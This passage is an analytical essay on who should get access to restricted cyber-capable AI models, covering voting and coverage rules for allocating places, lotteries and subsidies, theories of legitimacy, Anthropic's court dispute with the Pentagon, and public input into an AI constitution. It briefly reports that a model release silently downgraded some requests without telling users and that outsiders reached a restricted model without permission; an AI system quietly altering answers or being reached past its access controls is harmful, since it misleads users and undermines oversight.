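Some of the requirements are usefully specific. For example, a small testing firm with no recognised accreditation can qualify for the middle tier if it has been a registered business for at least a year, has two certified testers, makes information about its services public and provides a recent work sample. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government, but existing Glasswing members moved into that tier without a new review. Organisations that were admitted by an unpublished method in April therefore kept their advantage in October.

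In October Anthropic also listed broader reasons for refusing an applicant, including the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. The company did not say how much weight each factor carried, and by December the list was no longer on the page. Rejected applicants may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic describes no appeal to a second reviewer or to anyone outside the company.

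OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and Red adds specialised cyber models for approved organisations. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. A purchase doesn't guarantee admission, and OpenAI weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

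By September, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI Announced $1B in Defensive Tools for Water Utilities*. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* mentions public bodies with access to its cyber models, including a NATO agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, which OpenAI's troubleshooting guide doesn't name. An individual who fails verification can try again only if the system offers another attempt, and support staff can't overrule the result or explain the checks behind it.

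Neither company publishes a full list of members or the number of applicants it has refused. Their criteria help an applicant judge whether it qualifies, but not how it would rank against other qualified applicants if there were too few places. No developer is known to have used a formal rule to choose among qualified applicants, such as a proportional vote, a calculation of who protects the most people, or a lottery.

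### Ten places and two groups

Filling the places is much like electing a committee. In an approval election, each voter marks every candidate she would accept, and a rule selects the winners from these marks.

Suppose 100 voters are filling ten places. Sixty approve all the large US technology and finance firms and no one else, 40 approve all the hospitals and foreign utilities and no one else, and each side has at least ten candidates. Each firm gets 60 approvals and each hospital or utility gets 40, so if the ten candidates with the most approvals win, the firms take every place.

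The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed a different count in 1895, now called proportional approval voting. A voter's first approved member on the committee is worth one point, her second half a point, her third a third of a point, and so on. A voter with *m* approved members therefore contributes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*

and the committee with the highest total wins.

| Firms | Hospitals and utilities | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
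|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 175.7 | 0 | 175.7 |
| 7 | 3 | 155.6 | 73.3 | 228.9 |
| 6 | 4 | 147.0 | 83.3 | 230.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 137.0 | 91.3 | 228.3 |

Six firms and four hospitals or utilities win places. A seventh firm would add 60 × 1/7 ≈ 8.6 points, but the hospital or utility it replaced was adding 40 × 1/4 = 10. Replacing the sixth firm with a fifth hospital or utility would also lower the total, because the firm adds 60 × 1/6 = 10 points and its replacement would add only 40 × 1/5 = 8.

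With ten places, each tenth of the voters has a fair claim to one of them. In 2017 Haris Aziz and colleagues stated this idea as an exact condition. If a group makes up at least *k* tenths of the voters, and all of them approve the same *k* candidates, at least one voter in the group must have approved at least *k* members of the committee. If everyone in the group casts the same ballot, as here, the guarantee applies to all of them. Proportional approval voting always meets this condition, and nobody has to define the groups beforehand. If 30 of the 40 voters had approved only hospitals and ten only foreign utilities, the same count would have produced six firms, three hospitals and one utility.

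Voters can still gain under this method by hiding an approval. Suppose all 100 voters also approve an open-source foundation. It wins a place, along with six firms and three hospitals or utilities. But if 20 of the 40 voters who back hospitals and utilities pretend not to approve the foundation, it still gets in, while hospitals and utilities take four places and firms drop to five. The 20 voters appear worse represented than they are, so their other choices get more weight in the count.

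A proportional count cannot correct an unrepresentative list of voters. If a developer polled only its existing customers, the result would reflect only those customers' preferences.

### Places for those who protect the most people

Defenders of the all-firms result could object that places in a cybersecurity programme should go wherever they protect the most people, whether or not those people have access themselves. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer, including those that have never heard of the programme. A hospital that gets the place may protect only its own patients, and it probably can't repair Windows.

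This makes the election what mathematicians call a coverage problem. Each candidate protects a set of people, and the aim is to choose the candidates who together protect the most people, counting each person once. Suppose there are two places and four candidates.

| Candidate | People it protects | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | 100 million | |
| Bank | 90 million | All 90 million also depend on the cloud provider |
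| Maker of hospital software | 80 million | 50 million also depend on the cloud provider |
| Maker of power-grid software | 80 million | The cloud provider's other 50 million |

The two largest candidates, the cloud provider and the bank, protect 100 million people, because the cloud provider already covers everyone the bank does. The cloud provider and either software maker protect 130 million. The two software makers protect 160 million, so the best pair excludes the cloud provider, even though it is the largest candidate.

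A real programme can't check every combination, since there are about 22 million billion ways to choose ten members from 200 applicants. A common shortcut is to keep adding whichever candidate protects the most people not yet covered. In this example, the shortcut protects 130 million people, because it picks the cloud provider first. It always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage, which is reasonable when the data are rough.

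Coverage doesn't automatically favour either group in the election. It can use the same ballots if each voter's first approved member counts for one point and any others count for nothing.

| Value of a voter's first, second, third… approved member | Result with 60 and 40 voters |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | Ten firms |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | Six firms and four others |
| 1, 0, 0, … | Any mix with at least one from each group |

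Under the last rule, nine firms and one hospital do as well as six firms and four hospitals. But people vote for those they want in the programme, who may not be the ones who would protect them.

A serious coverage rule also has to allow for partial protection. It would choose the set of members *S* with the largest value of

Σ *h*<sub>*i*</sub> × (*q*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*))

where *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the harm an attack would do to person *i*, *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the chance of that attack if nobody gets a place, and *q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*S*) is the chance if the places go to *S*.

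To fill in those terms, a developer would need to know who depends on which software, which flaws attackers are likely to find, how quickly each member would repair its code, and how many users would install the repair. It would also need to know what members do with flaws they find in other people's software. Quartz (2026) reported that Glasswing partners had to keep their findings inside the programme until Anthropic revised the rules in May to let them share these with regulators, industry bodies and the public. That change probably widened the programme's coverage without adding members. Repairs matter at least as much as findings, and OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* acknowledges that vulnerability reports alone protect nobody.

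Anthropic's 100 million figure is a step towards coverage, but it measures each member's reach without accounting for overlap. "Most" of 150 organisations means at least 76, and 76 times 100 million is 7.6 billion, close to the world's population. The same people almost certainly appear in many of those estimates, so a new member with a reach of 100 million might add a great many people or hardly any.

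Coverage also has a moral weakness. If every person counts equally, a utility serving two million people in a small country will lose to a company serving 100 million nearly every time, even if the utility has no other help. A larger *h* for people without alternatives would correct this, but setting it raises the same problems as weighting votes by stakes. Proportional voting needs none of these estimates, and it gives the people at risk a say in who is trusted to protect them. Coverage seems the better rule for makers of widely used software, where dependence is at least partly measurable, but it is much less convincing for choosing between a hospital and a water utility.

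Developers can also help more organisations without handing out more places. In August, Anthropic began working with security companies to run Claude Mythos 5 inside their products (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The customer receives a list of suggested repairs, for example, but can't ask the model for an attack. A rural hospital could benefit without passing any vetting, provided it can afford the product.

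### Lotteries, prices and priority

A lottery among qualified applicants requires no forecasts, and lobbying can't influence the draw. It also tends to divide places in proportion to the applicant pool. If 60 firms and 40 hospitals and utilities enter a draw for ten places, the firms get six on average. In any single draw, though, the hospitals and utilities would have about a 15% chance of getting two places or fewer. Drawing six firms and four hospitals or utilities separately removes that risk. Because the winners are chosen at random, comparing their security with the losers' a few months later would also show fairly cleanly whether access had helped.

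A lottery gives a company whose code runs in a billion devices the same chance of a place as one with a few hundred customers. Lotteries therefore work best for choosing between applicants with nearly equal claims, after some other rule has dealt with the large differences.

Selling places to the highest bidder would favour applicants that protect themselves over those that protect others. Suppose a place would save a bank $5 million, while the volunteers who maintain a free code library could use it to save the library's users $50 million. The bank could bid up to $5 million, but the volunteers could bid only the money they have, however much their users would save. Ordinary usage fees can also exclude volunteers. Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview, once its free credits ran out, at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $125 per million written. A project that read a billion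 tokens and wrote 100 million would cost $37,500, a trivial sum for the bank but more than most volunteers could afford.

Subsidies help organisations pay the fees. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months. Security Affairs lists the priority groups as water and electricity utilities, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, the money went first to organisations in the United States and is credit for OpenAI's own products. The subsidy is therefore also a way for OpenAI to win customers. According to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, Anthropic's $15 million programme for state and local governments covers only its publicly available models. A public body can therefore have priority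 for a subsidy and still lack access to the strongest tools.

The best argument for giving public bodies priority is that their users can't leave after a breach. A household can't switch water suppliers the way it can switch banks. Public bodies also tend to have small security budgets. But a small town may have nobody able to use the model, in which case its place would do more good if it went to the company that makes its pumps' software. Public bodies also include intelligence agencies, which may prefer to exploit a flaw secretly rather than report it.

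A sensible programme could combine these rules. It might reserve some places for makers of widely used software and fill them by coverage, divide the rest among groups of users in proportion to a vote, and draw lots between applicants it can't rank on the evidence.

### Earlier access and stronger access

Most proposals to favour defenders concern when they get a model and how much of it. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called this "differential access". They proposed three levels of restriction, from promoting access to denying it by default. They argued that defenders should have priority even at the strictest level, so they can prepare before attackers get similar tools. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* makes much the same case for its two tiers.

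In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, which would end the defenders' head start. How long an organisation needs to make repairs should therefore affect when it is admitted. Suppose attackers will have a comparable model in six months, a utility needs five months to test and install repairs, and a software company needs two weeks. If the company joins at once and the utility joins in the third month, the utility will finish too late, but if they swap dates, both will finish in time.

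Stronger access means fewer refusals. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. They have a point, since Blue members got no relaxation on GPT-6 Astra. But Blue is also the tier open to individuals, and it is probably the easiest for an impostor to enter. Red requires stronger verification, which a large firm with a compliance department can supply more easily than a volunteer.

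## When is a developer's own decision legitimate?

A fair method of allocating places in a vetted programme doesn't establish who has the right to allocate them. If Anthropic had filled the first places for Claude Mythos Preview by lottery, a hospital that lost could still have asked what right the company had to run the lottery.

### The right to decide

Good results don't give a developer the right to decide, just as a sensible rule doesn't give authority to an official who lacks it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* reports that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. The discovery helps everyone who uses OpenBSD, but it doesn't settle who should choose the model's users.

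Public support doesn't create the right either, although sociologists since Max Weber have used "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that someone has the right to rule. That belief makes decisions easier to enforce, but it can be mistaken.

Results still count as evidence. A developer that keeps choosing badly weakens the argument that it should choose because it knows best.

A developer may not need any special right to choose who uses its model, but a choice that greatly affects outsiders needs more justification than a shopkeeper's decision to turn away a customer. The shopkeeper needs no public authority, and Anthropic gave nobody an order when it chose the first Mythos users. But Anthropic was also deciding whose software got repaired first, which affected a great many people who had never dealt with the company.

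### The case for the developer

Anthropic can base its claim to decide who uses its model on ownership. It paid to train the model, and the law normally lets owners choose their customers. Robert Nozick gave a strong version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it, because nobody is worse off than before the invention. But the owner of the last working water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, because his claim to it leaves others worse off than if nobody had claimed it.

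Like the drug, Mythos was something nobody had before Anthropic trained it. But a new drug doesn't spread the disease it treats, whereas a model that can write attacks adds to the danger outsiders face. In April Anthropic was investigating a report that members of a private online forum had got into Mythos without permission, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*. A hospital outside the programme therefore bore some of the risk and got none of the direct help. Ownership gives a developer a good claim to keep such a model from everyone, but a weaker claim to give some people access while the rest are exposed to the risk.

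Developers also know their models better than anyone else, which is a good reason to let them judge what a model can do, but choosing its users takes other knowledge too. Schneier on Security points out that language models do best on software like that in their training data, such as major browsers, and probably worst on medical devices and industrial controls. An attacker with expertise in one of those fields could make up for the model's weakness there. Anthropic's staff generally wouldn't know where to look for flaws in medical devices as a specialist would. Outsiders couldn't check the company's account of Mythos because Anthropic hadn't published how often the model raised false alarms.

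In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) argues that authority should depend on who has the relevant knowledge. Developers should have strong powers over whether a dangerous capability is released at all, since they see it first. But the organisation that uses a model and answers for the consequences should have the final say over particular actions, such as whether an AI agent may change a bank's live systems. Otherwise the developer has "authority without consequence". Wang compares official guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that all five divide responsibility, though the EU leans towards developers. The comparison shows what officials currently prefer, which is weak evidence about who ought to decide, and the paper also promotes a particular system for approving and recording AI actions. Its division of authority is sensible for developers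 and the organisations that use their models, but it doesn't address organisations denied access, such as a hospital left off the developer's list.

In April, the need for speed was a strong argument for letting Anthropic choose Mythos users itself, because no public body had that job and flaws would have gone unfixed while Congress created one. By the time Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June, it had had two months to write down its criteria. Urgency can excuse a company from consulting people before it acts, but the company can still explain its decision afterwards.

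Developers can also argue that whoever is held responsible for a harm should control the risk of it. If a Mythos user had launched an attack, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and lost customers. But it would hardly have been held responsible for refusing someone access. A clinic hacked through a flaw Mythos could have found would struggle to sue Anthropic for denying it access, and might never learn that the model would have helped.

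The remaining argument is that dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways to discipline an organisation, leaving and complaining. Leaving works well when several companies sell similar models, but in April OpenAI was also keeping its nearest equivalent, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public. Excluded defenders weren't helpless, since the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. But reproducing a known result is usually easier than finding it. Leaving also isn't an option for people who are affected by Anthropic's decision but aren't its customers, such as a hospital's patients.

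Customers also need to know what they are getting before they can choose to leave. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, it passed risky requests to an older model and told the user. But it didn't tell users when it downgraded requests that looked like attempts to train a smaller model on Fable's answers. AI researchers objected, and on 11 June Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible, as the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts. The complaint worked quickly, but AI researchers can get an AI company's attention more easily than most customers can.

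### The first Mythos users, by three standards

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought of authority as a service. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a person normally has authority over someone who would better follow the reasons she already has by accepting that person's directives than by working things out for herself. The directives should be based on those same reasons, and she should let them replace her own judgement rather than weigh them alongside her other reasons. Raz later added that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself.

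A hospital already has reason to want its software flaws fixed before attackers find them. If Microsoft can fix the hospital's Windows machines, the hospital may do better by accepting later access than by fighting for early access. Anthropic's decision about who gets access first then plausibly meets Raz's standard for the hospital. The decision is less likely to meet that standard for a maker of heart monitors, whose software Microsoft can't fix. Under Raz's test, a company can therefore have authority over some people and not others.

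Raz's standard also rules out choosing partners for the company's own commercial benefit. Amazon and Google, two of the eleven named partners, are investors in Anthropic. They also run a large share of the world's computing, which is a strong public reason to include them, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that reason or commercial benefit carried more weight.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a good decision can still be illegitimate. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's choices. A slave with a kind master is therefore unfree, even if the master never interferes. People escape domination when they can effectively contest the power over them. To do that, they need to be given reasons they can challenge, a way to raise the challenge, and a fair hearing.

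In April, the excluded hospital had no published criteria to challenge and nobody outside Anthropic to hear its case. Pettit argues that a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the patient. This partly answers a defender of the company who could say that withholding a new product isn't interference. The comparison is fair if Mythos was the only tool that could find the hospital's flaws in time, and much less fair if a public model would have found them too.

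Democratic authorisation is a different requirement: a decision that binds the public needs the public's approval, given directly or through elected representatives. Anthropic could argue that it had general approval, since legislatures and courts made the laws that let sellers choose their customers. But no legislature had considered a product like Mythos, and silence is hard to treat as consent. Schneier on Security credits Anthropic with trying to act responsibly but objects that a private company decided which infrastructure to defend first, at the expense of "people who never had a say".

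Changing a few details of the decision shows where the standards differ.

| How somebody picks the first users | Raz | Pettit | Democratic authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic chooses well, but gives no reasons and hears no appeals | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Anthropic chooses well by published criteria, and an independent panel hears appeals | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Congress lets Anthropic choose without appeal, and it chooses well | Pass | Fail | Pass |
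| Officials choose badly under a law that provides criteria and appeals | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The real decision belongs in the first row at best. Relying on Raz's test alone is risky because somebody has to judge whether the company chooses better than others would, and in April only Anthropic had the information to judge this. Published criteria and an independent appeal would satisfy Pettit and give outsiders some evidence for applying Raz's test. A company could adopt both without waiting for Congress. Those who insist on democratic authorisation would consider this an improvement but still want elected representatives to approve the criteria.

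### The Pentagon asks for all lawful uses

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic was restricting what an approved user could do. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and couldn't see how the military used the model.

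In the autumn of 2025, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

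The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, also had a practical complaint. He said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Amodei maintained the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". A call during an operation does look like operational decision-making, but its only purpose would have been to get permission for something the contract prohibited.

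*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the think tank America First Policy Institute, makes the Pentagon's case more moderately. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he thinks a military that depends on a model faces too much uncertainty if the vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors and gave it until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label officials had generally kept for companies linked to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry towards national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential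 to it.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

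### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two different procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled largely for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising the government, and had imposed the penalty without first giving it a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the law he relied on, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system.

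The Pentagon had worried that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports her view that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. Hearings can correct such mistakes, which is a good practical reason to hold them, apart from fairness.

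The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case under the other law. In April, it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

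Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what Anthropic does, not why (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

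The rulings conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. The law in the Washington case covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority read "manipulate" to include simply arranging or controlling it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic can't change a copy the military already runs, but it does train the next version. The Pentagon tests each version before approving it, so the practical risk depends on whether those tests would catch a refusal that Anthropic had trained into the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. Her worry is reasonable, but the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other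 AI models.

The judges disagreed about motive. Lin thought officials acted mainly because of what Anthropic had said in public, while the Washington majority thought the refusal was reason enough. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation supports both readings, since it cites the company's restrictive terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, though other federal agencies may use the model. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November. On 20 November, with the full court still undecided, Morse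 (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### May a company refuse?

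Neither court ordered Anthropic to allow the uses it had refused, and Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. This doesn't settle whether the company was right to refuse.

Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" shouldn't determine what the armed forces do. If companies can add their own limits to those in law, voters lose some control over defence policy, because they can't remove the executives who set those limits. Anthropic had declined to supply its own product for autonomous weapons. The objection would be decisive if the company had tried to stop the Pentagon from building them, but a law that permits something doesn't usually oblige anyone to help with it. Pfizer, for instance, refuses to sell its drugs for lethal injections, even in states where executions are lawful.

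The drug example also shows the limit of the argument, because many private refusals can add up to something like a veto. So many manufacturers refused that some states had trouble carrying out death sentences. The Pentagon was far from that position in February, with OpenAI ready to sign within hours. Switching did take time, and Freedom Bunker reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Still, a government with several suppliers and an enormous budget can find an alternative much more easily than a hospital that needed Mythos in April.

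Wang's principle is that whoever bears the consequences of a decision should make it. The paper is about businesses, but the principle gives the Pentagon some support because the department answers for its operations. However, the people a weapon might kill by mistake bear far worse consequences and have no say in the contract, which weakens the claim that the buyer's judgement should settle the matter.

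A company may legitimately refuse a lawful use if it states its limits before the sale, doesn't secretly alter the product, and leaves the government able to buy elsewhere. Anthropic met the first condition and, on the evidence in Lin's ruling, the second. The third mostly held. If only one developer had a model good enough for a vital defensive task, the democratic argument for compelling that developer would be much stronger. Even then, a law passed by Congress, with compensation and a hearing, would be easier to defend than Hegseth's three-day ultimatum.

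The ban on contractors is harder to defend than a decision to buy from someone else. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that Congress passed the law at issue in the San Francisco case after foreign spies had put malware on military networks. Saboteurs usually hide what they are doing, but Anthropic had disclosed its restrictions and argued about them for months.

### An election is not a blank cheque

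Elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide for the citizens they represent. But an election authorises them to act within the law, and doesn't by itself make each decision legitimate.

Trump's order to every agency had no apparent legal basis, according to an early analysis in Lawfare. One procurement law could have supported a government-wide ban, but only if the homeland security secretary and the director of national intelligence also issued orders, after giving Anthropic 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. Judge Lin later rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, even though no specific statute authorized the order. She ruled against the government mainly because it had retaliated against the company and failed to give it a hearing.

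The June export controls had a statutory basis, but officials published no criteria for applying the statute to AI models, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. Anthropic can afford lawyers to look for another way to challenge the controls, and in the Pentagon dispute it got a ruling in six months. Customers whose service stopped within ninety minutes had no comparable recourse.

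By Raz's standard, officials might have deserved obedience in June if they knew something about foreign spies that Anthropic didn't, but they were less likely than Anthropic to understand the model. According to the Stimson Center, Amazon alerted the White House to the weakness in Fable's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also makes competing models, so officials had good reason to consult someone without a commercial interest before they acted.

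By Pettit's standard, an official who can close a service without published reasons or an appeal dominates its users just as a company would. The Stimson Center also warns that officials can use model reviews and export controls to punish companies that defy them. The June controls came less than four months after the Pentagon dispute began. That timing doesn't prove retaliation, since the weakness in Fable was real and officials had been working with Anthropic on Mythos since April. Published criteria would have made it much easier to test whether the controls were retaliatory.

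Democratic authorisation works least well for foreigners. American voters can remove a president who restricts a model too much, but a hospital in Kenya can't, and the president has little electoral reason to consider it. A government can put its own citizens first and still consider how much a restriction harms people abroad, but officials gave no public sign of having done so. The Stimson Center predicts that some foreign governments will turn to Chinese models instead. That option limits American power a little, but it won't help a hospital that needs the best defensive tool this month.

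### What company leaders say about their own power

In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Amodei said that nobody had elected him or OpenAI's Sam Altman to make decisions about AI on society's behalf, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making them. During the Pentagon dispute he accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". In June 2026 he proposed that frontier models undergo tests and audits, and that a release that failed them could be blocked or reversed. Wang treats this as the clearest public case for developers' authority. That reading seems odd, because letting an outsider block releases would take some authority away from the developer.

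In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that such promises usually don't include the power to stop anything. At most AI companies, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but they can't block a decision. An evaluator with an employee's access would see far more than the public does, but couldn't add a hospital to an access list or delay a release.

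Anthropic's conduct suggests that the leaders' statements are sincere. The company gave up Pentagon business to keep its limits, and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. But a leader can sincerely believe that companies shouldn't hold this power and still keep using it for years while waiting for a law.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think a company can start without waiting for others. They want each company to disclose who inside it can stop a decision, who outside checks it, and what happens when AI systems build new ones faster than people can check them. A proper answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop, which somebody has already used or tested. They examined fifty older safeguards, such as referees in football and trading halts on stock exchanges, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted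 without waiting for the rest. The examples are suggestive, but a search that starts from safeguards still in use will mostly miss the single rules that failed.

Anthropic could have named the person who approved the list of first Mythos users and disclosed whether anyone had objected beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that such a record makes a company answer questions without making it change anything. A hospital left off the list would know whom to ask, but it would still need someone with the power to overrule that person.

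## What happened when AI companies asked the public?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have asked members of the public for advice on AI, usually in groups of 500 to 1,600 people. The companies mostly asked how a chatbot should behave, and they kept the final decision.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles for choosing between possible answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to write a constitution from public input. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned 38,252 votes into its text.

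They recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, matching the sample to the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

The participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants contributed 1,127 more. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for instance, because a constitution can't give a model the means to report anything. That reason is technically sound, but the rejection also excluded someone's view of what the system ought to do.

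Next, software sorted the participants by how they had voted. It found the two directions in which their votes differed most and used these to place each person on a flat map, with people who voted alike close together. It then divided the map into clusters by assigning each person to the nearest of several centres, moving each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeating until the clusters settled. The result was two opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, although the paper reports 1,002 participants.)

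Each statement then got a score for how well it did in both groups:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Huang and colleagues call this group-aware consensus. Two invented statements show how it differs from an ordinary vote.

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 |
| Second statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

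The first statement has more support overall, but the second has the higher score because neither group dislikes it much.

The organisers still had to decide how many statements to keep. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They did this mainly because they thought training was more likely to work with a text of similar length. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the second statement above would get in and the first would not. If the company's constitution had been longer, both might have passed.

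Finally, the organisers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They published the votes and their code, so a critic can repeat the count with a different cut-off.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. The score gives both groups equal influence, so a vote in the smaller group counts for nearly twice as much. But a minority gets this protection only if the software puts it in a group of its own. Suppose 5% of each group are disabled people who all reject a statement that everybody else accepts. The statement still scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily.

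### What the public's text changed

About half the concepts in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities, and more of its principles described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

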